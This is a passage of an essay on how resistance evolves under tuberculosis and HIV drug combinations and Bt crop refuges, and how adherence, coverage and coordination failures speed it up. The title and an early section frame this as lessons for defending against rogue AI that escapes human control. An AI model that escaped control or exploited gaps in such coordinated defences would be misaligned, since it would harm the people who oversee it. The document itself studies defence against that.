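# Adherence and coordination failures in resistance management, and what they imply for countermeasures against rogue AI

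## How resistance evolves and what resistance management asks of people

Resistance management means using a treatment in a way meant to delay or prevent the spread of resistance to it. For example, doctors give a tuberculosis patient four drugs instead of one, and farmers who grow an insect-killing crop plant part of their land with an ordinary variety. These plans run for months or years, and people often carry them out only in part. Patients miss doses, tuberculosis programmes lose track of the people they treat, and farmers plant the insect-killing crop on all their land.

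Many doctors and biologists blame these lapses for much of the resistance that has followed. If they are right, the lesson may also apply to defences against rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. Some of those defences would work only if many cloud providers and states applied them, and medicine and farming have decades of experience with defences that many parties apply unevenly.

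### Mutation and selection

Resistance is an inherited ability to survive a treatment that kills others of the same kind. *Biological lessons for strategic resistance management* (Blumstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) similarly defines it as a heritable property that reduces or removes the harm an agent does. Inheritance is important because a bacterium that survives through a genetic difference passes that difference on, while one the drug happened to miss has descendants as vulnerable as itself.

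Such differences arise by mutation, a change in the genetic material that often occurs when a cell copies it, whether or not a drug is present. In tuberculosis, resistance to a given drug appears once in every million to billion cell divisions, according to *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* (Colijn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011). A patient with active lung disease carries between a hundred million and ten billion bacteria, so a few that resist any one drug are very probably present before treatment starts. They usually stay rare, because many resistance mutations slow the bacteria's growth or harm them in some other way.

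Treatment changes which variants leave more descendants, which biologists call selection. Suppose 1,000 of a billion bacteria are resistant to a drug, which kills 99.9% of the susceptible bacteria and none of the resistant ones. About a million susceptible bacteria and all 1,000 resistant ones remain. The resistant share has risen from one in a million to about one in a thousand, although no individual bacterium has changed. A second round of treatment, with no regrowth in between, would raise the share to about half.

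Doctors saw this happen with streptomycin, the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes how Marjorie Pyle counted resistant bacteria in treated patients' sputum. In one patient, the resistant share rose from 1 in 88,750 to 1 in 367 within five weeks. D. A. Mitchison found that resistant bacteria could increase even while the total in the sputum was falling, so a patient might seem to be improving as the treatment began to fail.

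### The arithmetic of combination therapy

Combination therapy means giving several drugs at once, so that a survivor would need resistance to all of them. Take a billion organisms, and let each have a one-in-a-million chance of resisting drug A and a separate one-in-a-million chance of resisting drug B:

- expected number resistant to drug A: 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000
- expected number resistant to both: 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.001

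About 1,000 organisms survive drug A alone and can rebuild the population, but only about one patient in a thousand would carry even a single organism able to survive both drugs. The early trials supported this. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that Britain's Medical Research Council found streptomycin resistance in 70% of patients after 120 days on streptomycin alone, and in at most 9% of those who also took a drug called PAS.

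The calculation depends above all on both drugs reaching every organism at the same time and at full strength. If drug A works alone for a while, resistance to both drugs can evolve in two fairly likely steps. First, the 1,000 organisms that resist drug A multiply. Once their descendants number a million, the expected number that also resist drug B is one, and drug B will then select for it.

Functional monotherapy is a period in which only one drug of a combination is still active. Missed doses can cause it. In *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*, Feder, Harper and colleagues (2021) describe how short-lived drugs fade after a missed dose while a longer-lasting one remains, which lets virus resistant to the remaining drug grow. Long action, which doctors want in a drug, therefore exposes it to resistance if its partners are shorter-acting. Colijn and colleagues list other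 causes, which can affect even a patient who takes every tablet on time: counterfeit or poor-quality drugs, poor absorption from the gut, and cavities in the lung that some drugs hardly enter.

The multiplication also assumes that the two kinds of resistance are independent. That is fair for many drugs against tuberculosis and HIV, but weaker for bacteria in general, because one mechanism can protect a bacterium against several antibiotics and bacteria can pass resistance genes to one another. *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance* (Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues, 2024) pooled 29 trials with 5,054 patients and found no clear overall difference in acquired resistance between patients given more antibiotics and patients given fewer (odds ratio 1.23, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.25). Treatment with more antibiotics did better against the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter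 pylori* and worse against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Most of the trials were too small to settle the matter, so the result does not show that combinations fail, but it is a reason not to apply the tuberculosis arithmetic to every infection.

Mutation rates also vary. Gifford, Berríos-Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics*, grew the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* under two antibiotics whose concentrations they doubled daily over six days. They seeded some populations with "mutators", bacteria whose faulty DNA repair raises their mutation rate. Under the combination, these populations often evolved resistance to both drugs, while ordinary populations never did. The slow rise in concentration mattered because it gave the bacteria time to reproduce before the drugs reached full strength.

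Some multidrug resistance would appear even if every patient were treated promptly and never missed a dose, because it can arise before treatment begins. The simple calculation counts each organism once, but an infection grows over many generations. A bacterium that gains one resistance early may have many descendants in which the other can arise. The immune system also kills bacteria as the infection grows, so reaching a given population takes more cell divisions than the final count suggests. When Colijn and colleagues modelled both effects, they found resistance to both of the main tuberculosis drugs before treatment in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 infections, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the earlier estimates. Such resistance would still be rare, and Colijn and colleagues count lapses in treatment and the spread of resistant strains from person to person as major contributors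 to multidrug resistance.

### High doses and refuges

Farmers who grow Bt crops, which make an insect-killing protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, follow a different plan, called the high-dose and refuge strategy. The crop makes enough of the protein to kill all but the most resistant insects, and the farmer also plants a refuge, an area without the protein where susceptible insects survive. The plan relies on the resistant survivors mating with insects from the refuge. An insect inherits two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and resistance is recessive if an insect needs two resistance copies to survive on the crop. Suppose that one in a thousand copies of the gene confers resistance. With random mating, about two insects in a thousand carry one resistance copy, and only one in a million carries two. The high dose kills the single-copy insects, and the few double-copy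 survivors mate mostly with the many susceptible insects that fly in from the refuge. Their offspring carry one resistance copy each, so the Bt crop kills them (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019, *Governing evolution*).

The strategy delays resistance but does not prevent it, since offspring with one copy of the resistance gene survive if they feed in the refuge. It also depends on the dose. Blumstein and colleagues note that a high dose can make resistance recessive in practice, while a lower one may spare insects with one copy. Field records fit the theory. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) cites a review of single-protein Bt crops in which resistance was recessive in six of the nine cases where resistant insects had stayed below 1%, and in none of the five where resistance had made the crop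 less effective.

### Too little treatment and too much

A patient who misses doses and a farmer who plants no refuge can both speed up resistance, but the patient is treating too little and the farmer too much. When the patient misses doses, susceptible organisms survive and multiply, which produces new mutants. If one drug in a combination stays in the body longer than the others, organisms that resist it also gain an advantage. When the farmer plants no refuge, no susceptible insects survive, so the resistant ones can mate only with one another, and their offspring inherit two copies of the resistance gene.

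The contrast comes from how the organisms reproduce. A bacterium multiplies by dividing, so susceptible neighbours cannot dilute the resistance it passes on, and an untreated corner of a lung is a place where mutants can arise. Insects mate, so susceptible insects from an untreated strip of maize can dilute resistance by breeding with resistant ones. A treatment that reaches only 80% of its target could therefore hasten or delay resistance, depending on how the survivors in the other 20% affect the resistant organisms.

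Susceptible bacteria do restrain resistant ones in one way, by competing with them for food and space. *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) uses this competition to question Alexander Fleming's old rule that a doctor who gives penicillin should give enough of it. In their model, the probability that resistance emerges in a patient at drug concentration *c* is about 1 − e^(−*H*(*c*)), where the hazard *H*(*c*) is the sum of the hazard from mutants that arise during treatment and the hazard from resistant organisms already present when it begins. A higher dose reduces the supply of new mutants by killing susceptible organisms faster, but it also removes the competitors that had suppressed resistant organisms. With no drug, resistant strains gain no advantage, and at an impossibly high concentration nothing survives, so the hazard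 peaks somewhere in between. The best dose is then either the highest that a patient can tolerate or the lowest that still works. *How competition governs whether moderate or aggressive treatment minimizes antibiotic resistance* (Colijn and Cohen, 2015) likewise finds that the better choice depends on how strongly the resistant and susceptible strains compete.

Whether a lapse raises the risk of resistance therefore depends on which side of the peak it leaves the patient. If a patient takes almost none of a drug, they stay ill but the drug selects only weakly for resistance, while a patient who takes a middling amount may face the highest risk of resistance. This doesn't justify missing doses of a good combination. Day and Read limit their argument to strains that no safe dose can suppress, and they exclude the recommended combinations for HIV, where they see no resistance problem as long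 as patients take the drugs in full.

### Adherence, compliance, coverage and coordination

People use "non-compliance" for several different failings that need different remedies. Adherence is how closely a patient's actual doses match the prescribed ones. A patient who takes 27 of 30 prescribed tablets has 90% adherence.

Compliance is whether a person or organisation follows a rule that others have set. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, requires each seed company to refuse Bt seed to growers it has found breaking the refuge rules twice within five years. Carrière and colleagues point out that the refusal applies only to that company, so the grower can buy from another.

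Coverage is the share of patients, fields or computers that receive a countermeasure. A clinic that treats 60 of the 100 people with tuberculosis in its district has 60% coverage, even if all 60 take every tablet.

A coordination failure is an outcome in which parties would all gain by acting together, but each has reason not to act alone. Growers face this problem with refuges. A grower who plants one bears the cost this season, while every grower nearby benefits later because the crop can still kill the insects. Carrière and colleagues class the pests' susceptibility as a common-pool resource, which any one user can deplete at the expense of all.

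Each of these can occur without the others. China has never required refuges for Bt cotton, so a Chinese cotton grower without one breaks no rule. Yet northern China has had very large refuges, because farmers there grow so much maize and other crops that the same insect eats. If a refuge rule required too little land, resistance would spread even if every grower in a district obeyed it. A patient who forgets tablets is not part of a coordination failure in any useful sense, since he would gain by taking them whatever other patients did.

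### What would count as evidence

To show that partial uptake of a sound plan recreated selection for resistance, we need evidence that resistance spread further than it would have if people had applied the plan in full. Finding lapses and resistance in the same place is not enough. The article *Insights into the processes that drive the evolution of drug resistance* cites a clinical study in which 62 of 1,671 tuberculosis samples (3.7%) that had been susceptible to four drugs acquired some form of resistance during standard treatment. That is far more than multiplying the mutation rates would suggest, but the figure alone is not enough to distinguish the effect of missed doses from that of poor absorption.

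Stronger evidence would be a dose-response relation, in which resistance varies with the amount of treatment as the theory predicts. The Medical Research Council found one when it compared daily doses of PAS given with streptomycin. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that 5 grams was enough to make patients better, but after five months 41% of the patients on that dose had streptomycin resistance, against 7% on 20 grams. The lower dose of PAS was too weak to prevent selection for resistance. However, doctors set those doses, so the result shows that under-treatment can lead to resistance but not how often patients' own lapses do. The relation between lapses and resistance also need not be a straight line, because the risk of resistance peaks at intermediate doses, and the curves found in HIV patients differ between classes of drug.

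A trial could get closer by giving some randomly chosen patients more help with taking their drugs, then counting new resistance in both groups. Trials rarely measure new resistance. Of the 42 that Siedentop and colleagues reviewed, only nine explicitly defined a resistance outcome.

Whole farming regions are hard to randomise, so the evidence on refuges comes mostly from comparing places or periods. *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* (Guan, Dai and colleagues, 2023) tracked the bollworm across six Chinese provinces for 15 years. A resistance mutation rose from 0.1% to 10% of gene copies between 2006 and 2016, then stayed level until 2020. Meanwhile, farmers moved out of cotton for economic reasons, and the effective refuge grew from an average of 66% before 2016 to 85% afterwards. In a simulation without refuges, the mutation passed 75% within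 a year. With all the refuge plants included, the simulation gave 13% for 2020, close to the 10% observed. Changes in insecticide spraying did not explain why the mutation stopped spreading. This is good evidence that refuges matter, even for resistance that is not recessive, though it rests on a single region and a model.

It would count against the claim if resistance were as common among people who followed the plan as among those who did not, or if it had been present before treatment or had arrived from another patient or farm. So would another cause that explained the facts equally well. For example, parts of the body that only one HIV drug reaches can favour the same partly resistant viruses as missed doses do. Feder and colleagues, who modelled both, caution that an intuitively convincing model need not be true.

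## Missed doses and resistance in HIV treatment

Doctors treat HIV with several drugs at once, usually three. The drugs stop the virus from infecting new cells but do not cure the patient. Some infected cells lie dormant for decades and can restart the infection once treatment stops, so patients take the drugs for life. Clinics regularly test their blood for the virus, which gives researchers long records of how people took their treatment and how well it worked.

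The virus also evolves quickly. In an untreated patient, it infects about a billion new cells a day, and about one infection in three produces a new mutation (Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2018, *Insight into treatment of HIV infection from viral dynamics models*). Each position in the virus's genes therefore changes some 30,000 times a day (10⁹ infections × 3 × 10⁻⁵ mutations per position). As in tuberculosis, mutants resistant to any given drug almost certainly exist before treatment starts, so doctors combine drugs.

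### The bell-shaped curve

Researchers at first expected the risk of resistance to follow a bell-shaped curve as adherence rises, just as it can peak at intermediate doses. In a patient who takes almost no drug, the virus multiplies freely but resistance brings no advantage. In a patient who takes every dose, a mutant would have a large advantage, but few arise because the virus hardly multiplies. In a patient who takes only some doses, the virus still multiplies and there is enough drug to favour the mutants.

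In a toy model, the level of adherence at which the risk of resistance peaks depends on how well the drugs suppress the virus. Let *a* be adherence, and let *s* be the share of viral replication that the drugs stop in a patient who takes every dose. If selection is proportional to *a* and the remaining replication is proportional to 1 − *sa*, the risk of resistance is proportional to *a*(1 − *sa*), which peaks at *a* = 1/(2*s*). With perfect drugs (*s* = 1), the risk peaks at 50% adherence and falls to zero at 100%. With drugs that stop 60% of replication, it peaks at 83% adherence, and a patient who takes every dose has a risk only 4% below the maximum.

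The first estimate from patient data looked more like the second case. Bangsberg, Porco and colleagues (2004), in *Modeling the HIV protease inhibitor adherence-resistance curve by use of empirically derived estimates*, studied protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that the virus needs to mature. Their statistical model combined patient data on how viral suppression and the build-up of resistance mutations each varied with adherence. Resistance developed fastest at 87% adherence, and the rate was only modestly lower at 100%. When they assumed more potent drugs, the overall rate of resistance fell and the peak moved to lower adherence, as it does in the toy model.

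In the late 1990s, some doctors withheld the new drug combinations from patients they expected to miss doses, partly for fear of creating resistant virus. But according to the 2004 estimate, the risk of resistance was greatest among patients whom most doctors would have called fairly reliable.

### Refill records in British Columbia

The Canadian province of British Columbia supplies HIV drugs free through one central programme, so its pharmacy records cover nearly everyone on treatment. Harrigan, Hogg and colleagues (2005), in *Predictors of HIV Drug-Resistance Mutations in a Large Antiretroviral-Naive Cohort*, used those records to follow 1,191 adults who began their first treatment between August 1996 and September 1999. They estimated adherence from the share of the first year that each patient's refills covered. Over 30 months they tested every blood sample with more than 1,000 copies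 of the virus per millilitre for resistance mutations, which they found in 298 people (25%).

The rate of resistance followed a lopsided bell curve, rising and then falling as patients collected more of their refills. Harrigan and colleagues compared groups by hazard ratio, the rate at which resistance appeared in one group divided by the rate in another. Patients who collected 80% to 90% of their refills had 4.15 times the rate of those who collected less than 20%. The rate in the second group was low because their virus was mostly growing without any drug to hold it back, not because treatment was succeeding.

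Refill records don't show whether patients swallowed the tablets they collected, so Harrigan and colleagues also measured drug concentrations in two blood samples from the first year. Among patients with more than 95% of their refills, those whose concentrations were abnormally low both times had 4.57 times the rate of resistance of the least adherent group. Those with consistently normal concentrations had a low risk, similar to that of people who had taken little treatment. Only 30% of all patients had both near-perfect refills and normal concentrations. Some of the low readings may have come from fast metabolism or poor absorption rather than missed doses, although earlier work had found that concentrations track pill counts fairly well.

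Harrigan and colleagues may have undercounted resistance among adherent patients, because they assumed that patients with fewer than 1,000 copies had no resistance, and adherent patients are the most likely to fall below that threshold. A second analysis, restricted to patients whose virus they had sequenced, gave consistent results. But the study was observational, and people who take 85% of their tablets may differ from others in ways that the records do not capture.

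Braithwaite, Shechter and colleagues (2006), in *Explaining variability in the relationship between antiretroviral adherence and HIV mutation accumulation*, asked why the bell curve was tall in some patients and almost flat in others. They found 493 titles but only two groups of patients with suitable data and enough follow-up. Patients with partial adherence accumulated mutations at 2.7 times the rate of those with complete adherence in the British Columbia group, and at 1.4 times the rate in the other group, called REACH. A computer simulation came close to both figures, and most of the difference came from how much HIV treatment the patients had already had. People with earlier treatment often carry virus that already resists some drugs, so even full adherence suppresses it less well. In the toy model, this corresponds to a lower *s*, which flattens the curve near 100% adherence.

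Resistance at the time depended heavily on past treatment. Harrigan and colleagues cite an American survey estimating that about half of treated patients carried virus with reduced susceptibility. They attribute the difference from their own figure of 25% to the many Americans who had started treatment earlier, often on one or two drugs. Much of that resistance came from doctors prescribing the best drugs they had rather than from patients missing doses.

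### Different curves for different drugs

Gardner and colleagues later compared drug classes using data from an American trial that recruited patients between 1999 and 2002. Aidsmap, an HIV news service, reported the results. Of the patients, 457 started on a protease inhibitor and 446 on a non-nucleoside reverse transcriptase inhibitor (NNRTI), such as efavirenz or nevirapine. NNRTIs block the enzyme that copies the virus's genes into DNA. Everyone also took two older drugs, both nucleoside inhibitors, which act on the same enzyme in a different way.

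Gardner and colleagues found no association between adherence and resistance to protease inhibitors. The virus returned in 71% of patients taking these drugs, but only 8% of those had virus that resisted protease inhibitors. In the NNRTI group, the virus returned in 59%, and a quarter of those had NNRTI resistance. Lower adherence was strongly associated with resistance in this group, with hazard ratios of 2.3 for patients who took 80% to 99% of their doses and 6.5 for those who took 79% or less. Resistance to the nucleoside inhibitors also rose as adherence fell, whichever drug patients took with them.

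The NNRTI figures do not show a bell-shaped relationship between adherence and resistance, but they do not rule one out. The lowest adherence group covers everyone from 0% to 79%, so a fall in risk among people who took very few tablets could go undetected. The protease inhibitor results are an imperfect guide to later drugs. Only 21% of that group took a "boosted" version, in which a second drug slows the body's breakdown of the first, and almost two-thirds took nelfinavir, which doctors no longer recommend as a first treatment.

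How much adherence a patient needs also depends on the drug. *Adherence-resistance Relationships to Combination HIV Antiretroviral Therapy* cites several studies in which complete viral suppression was common among people who took 70% of their NNRTIs or boosted protease inhibitors. But *Relationship between minority nonnucleoside reverse transcriptase inhibitor resistance mutations, adherence, and the risk of virologic failure* (Li, Paredes and colleagues, 2012), which pooled 768 patients from three trials of NNRTI combinations, found a higher risk of treatment failure at every level below 95%. Compared with patients who took at least 95% of their doses, the risk was 2.0 times as high at 80–94%, 3.1 times at 60–79% and 12.6 times below 60%. Both findings can be true, since most people at 70% may do well and still have a higher risk than people at 95%. Patients also tend to overstate how many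 tablets they take, so someone who reports 90% may be taking less.

Li and colleagues also looked for resistant viruses that were present before treatment but too rare for a standard test to detect. Among patients who took at least 95% of their doses, those with such viruses had 3.6 times the risk of treatment failure. Below 60% adherence the ratio was only 1.7, probably because treatment failed in so many of those patients anyway. Some failures in people who take nearly every tablet therefore have little to do with missed doses.

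### Why the classes differ

Hill and colleagues explain these patterns with a model that brings together laboratory measurements of each drug, the virus's mutation rate, and the doses a patient takes or misses. The laboratory work gives the share of infections that go ahead in spite of the drug:

share unaffected = 1 / (1 + (*D* / IC₅₀)^*m*)

Here *D* is the drug's concentration, IC₅₀ is the concentration that halves the number of infections, and *m* is the slope, which determines how sharply the effect changes with concentration. The slope is about 1 for nucleoside inhibitors, about 1.7 for NNRTIs, and between 2 and 4.5 for protease inhibitors. At ten times the IC₅₀, a drug with a slope of 1 lets through 9% of infections, while one with a slope of 3 lets through 0.1%.

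The slope also affects how quickly a drug stops working after a missed dose. A drug's half-life is the time its concentration takes to fall by half. A drug with a slope of 3 takes 3.3 half-lives to go from blocking 99.9% of infections to blocking half of them, while a drug with a slope of 1.7 takes 5.9. A drug with a steep slope and a short half-life therefore goes quickly from nearly full effect to very little.

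That speed matters because of the mutant selection window, the range of concentrations in which a mutant outgrows the original virus. Hill and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary drug that has a slope of 1. Without the drug, each infected cell infects ten others. The mutant spreads half as well as the original virus, but its IC₅₀ is ten times as high. Putting those numbers into the equation gives four ranges:

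| Drug concentration (multiples of the original virus's IC₅₀) | What grows |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | Both viruses, the original faster |
| 1.25 to 9 | Both viruses, the mutant faster |
| 9 to 40 | Only the mutant |
| Above 40 | Neither |

The window runs from 1.25 to 40, a 32-fold range, so a falling concentration takes five half-lives to cross it. That takes 30 hours for a drug with a six-hour half-life and ten days for one with a 48-hour half-life.

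In the full model, NNRTIs were prone to resistance across a wide range of low to moderate adherence, because they last a long time in the body, their slopes are fairly shallow, and a single mutation can greatly protect the virus from them. Boosted protease inhibitors spend little time in the window, so when patients miss many doses, treatment is more likely to fail with the original, still susceptible virus. The same drugs could work again if those patients took them. This fits what Gardner and colleagues saw, so a doctor who sees the virus return cannot assume that it has become resistant.

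### Functional monotherapy after the last dose

A combination adds another difficulty, because its drugs leave the body at different speeds. Suppose a patient takes two drugs once a day, and each dose brings both to 16 times the level needed to stop the virus. One drug has a half-life of 48 hours and the other 8 hours. Since 16 is 2⁴, each drug stays active for four half-lives after the last dose:

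- longer-lasting drug: 4 × 48 = 192 hours
- shorter-lasting drug: 4 × 8 = 32 hours
- longer-lasting drug alone: 192 − 32 = 160 hours

The patient is on functional monotherapy for 160 hours, nearly a week, even though he started and stopped both drugs together. A patient who never misses a dose avoids this, because 24 hours after each dose the shorter-lasting drug is still at twice the level needed. The NNRTI efavirenz is a real example of a long-lasting drug, and it can stay in the blood for two weeks or more after the last tablet.

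By the same numbers, scattered missed doses leave the longer-lasting drug acting alone for more time than one long interruption does. A patient who misses 30 doses in a year has 92% adherence whether the missed doses are scattered or consecutive. Each isolated missed dose leaves 48 hours between tablets, and the longer-lasting drug acts alone for 16 of those hours. If he never misses two doses in a row, those periods add up to 480 hours. If he misses all 30 in a row, the longer-lasting drug acts alone for only 160 hours, and then for 23 days there is not enough of either drug to stop the virus.

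The risk depends on how the time on one drug is spread out, as well as on the total. Hill and colleagues describe earlier work by Wahl and Nowak, who found that resistant virus is more likely to flourish when a patient spaces his doses evenly than when he takes the same number in clumps. But Wahl and Nowak assumed that resistant virus is always present. If it is absent or very rare, 16 hours gives it little opportunity, because an infected cell lives for about a day and the full combination soon returns. An unbroken 160 hours allows several rounds of infection. Feder and colleagues note that non-resistant virus can also start growing again once drug concentrations fall far enough, and a growing population produces new mutants. Which pattern is worse depends on the drugs and the virus already in the patient, and a refill percentage doesn't show which pattern a patient followed.

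Putting all the drugs in one pill prevents a patient from taking some without the others, as he might if he ran out of one or skipped the one that made him ill. In Hill and colleagues' model, this can determine whether resistance can evolve at all under some drug combinations. But a single pill doesn't equalize the drugs' half-lives, so its makers also have to choose drugs whose levels fall at similar rates or to which the virus can't easily evolve resistance.

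### What dolutegravir changed

Most of the evidence so far concerns drugs that doctors now seldom use as a first treatment. The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends combinations based on dolutegravir, which blocks integrase, the enzyme that inserts the virus's genes into a cell's DNA. Many patients in Africa take it in one daily pill with two nucleoside inhibitors, tenofovir and lamivudine. Integrase inhibitors have a shallow dose-response slope of about 1, which cannot explain why dolutegravir has done so well. Its main advantage is a high genetic barrier, meaning that the virus does not easily evolve resistance to it.

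WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2025) reports that in low- and middle-income countries, more than 95% of adults who stay in care on these combinations suppress the virus within 6 to 24 months. Surveys in four countries found dolutegravir resistance in 3.9% to 19.6% of people who still had detectable virus while taking the drug. WHO's *HIV drug resistance* (2024) had already reported that such resistance was emerging at levels above those in clinical trials.

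The top of that range comes from people with a long history of treatment, and it matches a survey that Bhatt (2025) reported from Gaza province in Mozambique. The survey covered 717 adults who had switched from an NNRTI combination to the dolutegravir pill. About six months after the switch, 217 of them had at least 1,000 copies of the virus per millilitre. Patients whose viral load remained high after three adherence counselling sessions had a resistance test. Of the 183 with a usable result, 36 (19.6%) had intermediate or high resistance to dolutegravir, and 12 of those 36 had virus resistant to all three drugs in the pill.

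The other 147 did not have that level of resistance, so the drug should still have worked against most of their virus. The most likely explanation is that many were not taking enough of it, despite the counselling. More counselling might come too late for the 36. Patients with uncontrolled virus before the switch had about twice the odds of failing after it, which suggests that some of them started the new pill with virus already resistant to part of it.

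aidsmap's *Dolutegravir resistance has not risen in Lesotho cohort* (November 2026) describes a study that supports that reading. By April 2026, the study had followed 26,919 people on dolutegravir for at least a year. Researchers identified 745 with repeatedly detectable virus and obtained resistance results for 298 of them. Twenty-four (8.1%) had resistance to dolutegravir. Twenty of those 24 also had a result for the third drug in their regimen, taken with dolutegravir and lamivudine. Twelve of the 20 (60%) had virus resistant to that drug too, compared with 10 of 226 people (4.4%) without dolutegravir resistance.

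One patient's history suggests how this can happen. The virus already resisted lamivudine before the switch. On the new combination, the viral load fell but was never fully suppressed, and dolutegravir resistance appeared about a year and a half later. If the virus already resists the companion drugs, a patient can be on functional monotherapy, or close to it, even while taking every tablet. The study cannot prove that the weakened companion drugs caused the later resistance, since the virus may have acquired the mutations in a different order in other patients.

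If 8.1% of all 745 people in the Lesotho group had resistance, that would be about 60 people, or roughly 2 in every 1,000 people on dolutegravir, including those without detectable virus. In British Columbia in the late 1990s, 1 in 4 people who started treatment had a resistance mutation within 30 months. The comparison is rough, because the Canadian study counted resistance to any drug and the Lesotho figure leaves out people who had dropped out of care. But these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, and better drugs are the obvious reason for much of it.

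It is less clear whether this will last. WHO cites a modelling study from South Africa that projects resistance among people failing dolutegravir treatment will rise from 18% in 2023 to 42% by 2035 if nobody acts to prevent it. A study in Lesotho found no rise over three years, but it had only 24 resistant cases and could have missed a moderate increase. Three years is also short compared with the twelve covered by the projection.

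### Injections that last for months

Long-acting injections should remove the most common kind of lapse, since a patient injected every two months has no daily tablet to forget. But if the patient misses an injection, the drug's concentration declines over months instead of hours or days, because the drug seeps slowly from the injection site. If an injected drug had a half-life of six weeks and started at 16 times the level needed, it would remain active for 24 weeks. It would then take five half-lives, or 30 weeks, to cross a selection window as wide as the one in the table.

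The long tail is more dangerous in treatment than in prevention. A patient being treated already carries the virus, some of it in dormant cells that can reactivate during the tail. If he misses an injection and takes no tablets instead, the remaining drug could favour resistant virus for months. Someone who uses the drug to avoid infection has no virus to select, unless he becomes infected while the concentration is falling or was already infected without knowing it. Hill and colleagues noted in 2018 that researchers worried about resistance after missed long-acting doses, and saw modelling as a way to explore the risk in advance.

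How well injected treatment works also depends on the resistance patients already have. One combination pairs cabotegravir, an integrase inhibitor, with rilpivirine, an NNRTI. WHO reports that rilpivirine resistance raises the risk of failure on this combination, and that its prevalence before first treatment ranged from zero in a survey in Tajikistan to 16.6% in Eswatini. In a country like Eswatini, some patients would effectively start with one working drug, so WHO advises testing for resistance before treatment in some settings.

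The consequences of resistance differ between prevention drugs. If people become infected while using cabotegravir, their virus may also resist dolutegravir, the main treatment they would then need. Lenacapavir, which is given every six months, has no cross-resistance with the treatments WHO recommends, and most mutations that cause resistance to it make the virus multiply less well. WHO stresses that infections are extremely rare among people who use either drug as prescribed, so the risks of resistance must be weighed against the many infections the injections prevent. By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026), and cheap generic versions should follow in 2027.

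People taking preventive tablets can develop resistance without missing doses. WHO reviewed 310 infections in people on preventive tablets containing tenofovir and found resistance to tenofovir or lamivudine in 20%. Resistance was more than ten times as common when people had started the tablets during an undiagnosed infection. The tablets contain too few drugs to treat an established infection, so a lapse in testing can lead to resistance even in someone who takes every dose.

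### When the drugs do not arrive

Adherence figures do not usually record why a patient missed a dose. The patient may have forgotten, stopped because of side effects, or hidden the tablets from family, or the clinic may have run out or closed. In British Columbia, where one programme supplied the drugs free, shortages probably explain few of the missing refills. In a country with an irregular supply, a missing refill is weaker evidence about the patient's behaviour. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Monitoring HIV Drug Resistance Fact Sheet* explains that treatment often fails because patients did not complete it, and recommends support and education. These would help patients who struggle to take their tablets, but would not fix a shortage at the clinic.

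Drug supply has become less secure. UNAIDS reports that international HIV assistance fell by 18% in 2025, and its director, Winnie Byanyima, writes that people are missing treatment as a result. The number of people on treatment still rose slightly, from 31.6 million at the end of 2024 (WHO) to 32.1 million in the UNAIDS report. This total can rise even while many patients go without drugs for a time, because it includes new and returning patients. It also does not measure how long anyone went without drugs.

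How a shortage affects resistance would depend on how the drugs run out. If a clinic closes and its patients stop a combination pill at once, each goes through one period when only the longest-lasting drug is active. Mostly susceptible virus then returns, which is bad for the patient but may leave the same drugs usable. A patient who fears a shortage might instead stretch his supply by taking a pill every other day. With the two drugs in the earlier example, he would be on one drug for 16 of every 48 hours for as long as he kept it up. A clinic that ran short of one drug and handed out the rest would cause functional monotherapy more directly.

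Cuts to laboratories could add to the problem even where drug supplies continue. WHO's advice for preventing resistance includes regular tests for the virus and a quick change of drugs once treatment failure is confirmed. Without those tests, a patient can stay for years on a combination that no longer controls the virus, while the virus accumulates mutations and perhaps passes to others in resistant form. In Lesotho, 15 of the 24 people with dolutegravir resistance did not yet meet WHO's definition of treatment failure, which requires two consecutive results of at least 1,000 copies. A programme that tested for resistance only in people who met that definition would have missed those 15.

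So far there is little direct evidence on whether the cuts have increased resistance. The Lesotho data run to April 2026, after the fall in aid, and show no rise in resistance. But researchers could only test people who were still attending clinics, so those who had lost their treatment altogether were the least likely to be tested.

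## Directly observed therapy and drug-resistant tuberculosis

Curing tuberculosis takes at least six months of tablets. The standard course is usually two months of isoniazid, rifampicin, pyrazinamide and ethambutol, followed by four months of isoniazid and rifampicin. The drugs kill most of the fast-dividing bacteria in the first weeks. The later months are for bacteria that divide slowly or hardly at all, which are harder to kill and can cause a relapse if treatment stops early. By then most patients feel well, and many need to get back to work.

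In directly observed therapy (DOT), another person, such as a nurse, volunteer or relative, watches the patient swallow each dose and records it. WHO endorsed DOT in 1994, and it became the standard of care, partly because its supporters saw it as essential for preventing resistance.

DOT is one part of DOTS, a wider WHO programme. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Administered vs Directly Observed Therapy Effect on Microbiologic Failure* (Pasipanodya and Gumbo, 2013) lists the other four parts as political commitment from governments, better laboratories, a continuous supply of good drugs, and records of how each patient and the programme are doing. Observation is the most expensive of the five. A country that adopts DOTS could see resistance fall even if watching patients made no difference, because reliable drugs and better diagnosis help.

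### New York and Texas

Evidence from the United States made DOT famous. Tuberculosis had been rising in New York City for more than a decade when a 1991 survey found multidrug-resistant strains, which resist at least isoniazid and rifampicin, in about a fifth of patients. The city sent outreach workers to watch patients take their tablets in clinics, at home and on the street. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues, 1995) reported that cases fell by about a fifth between 1992 and 1994, and that multidrug-resistant cases fell faster.

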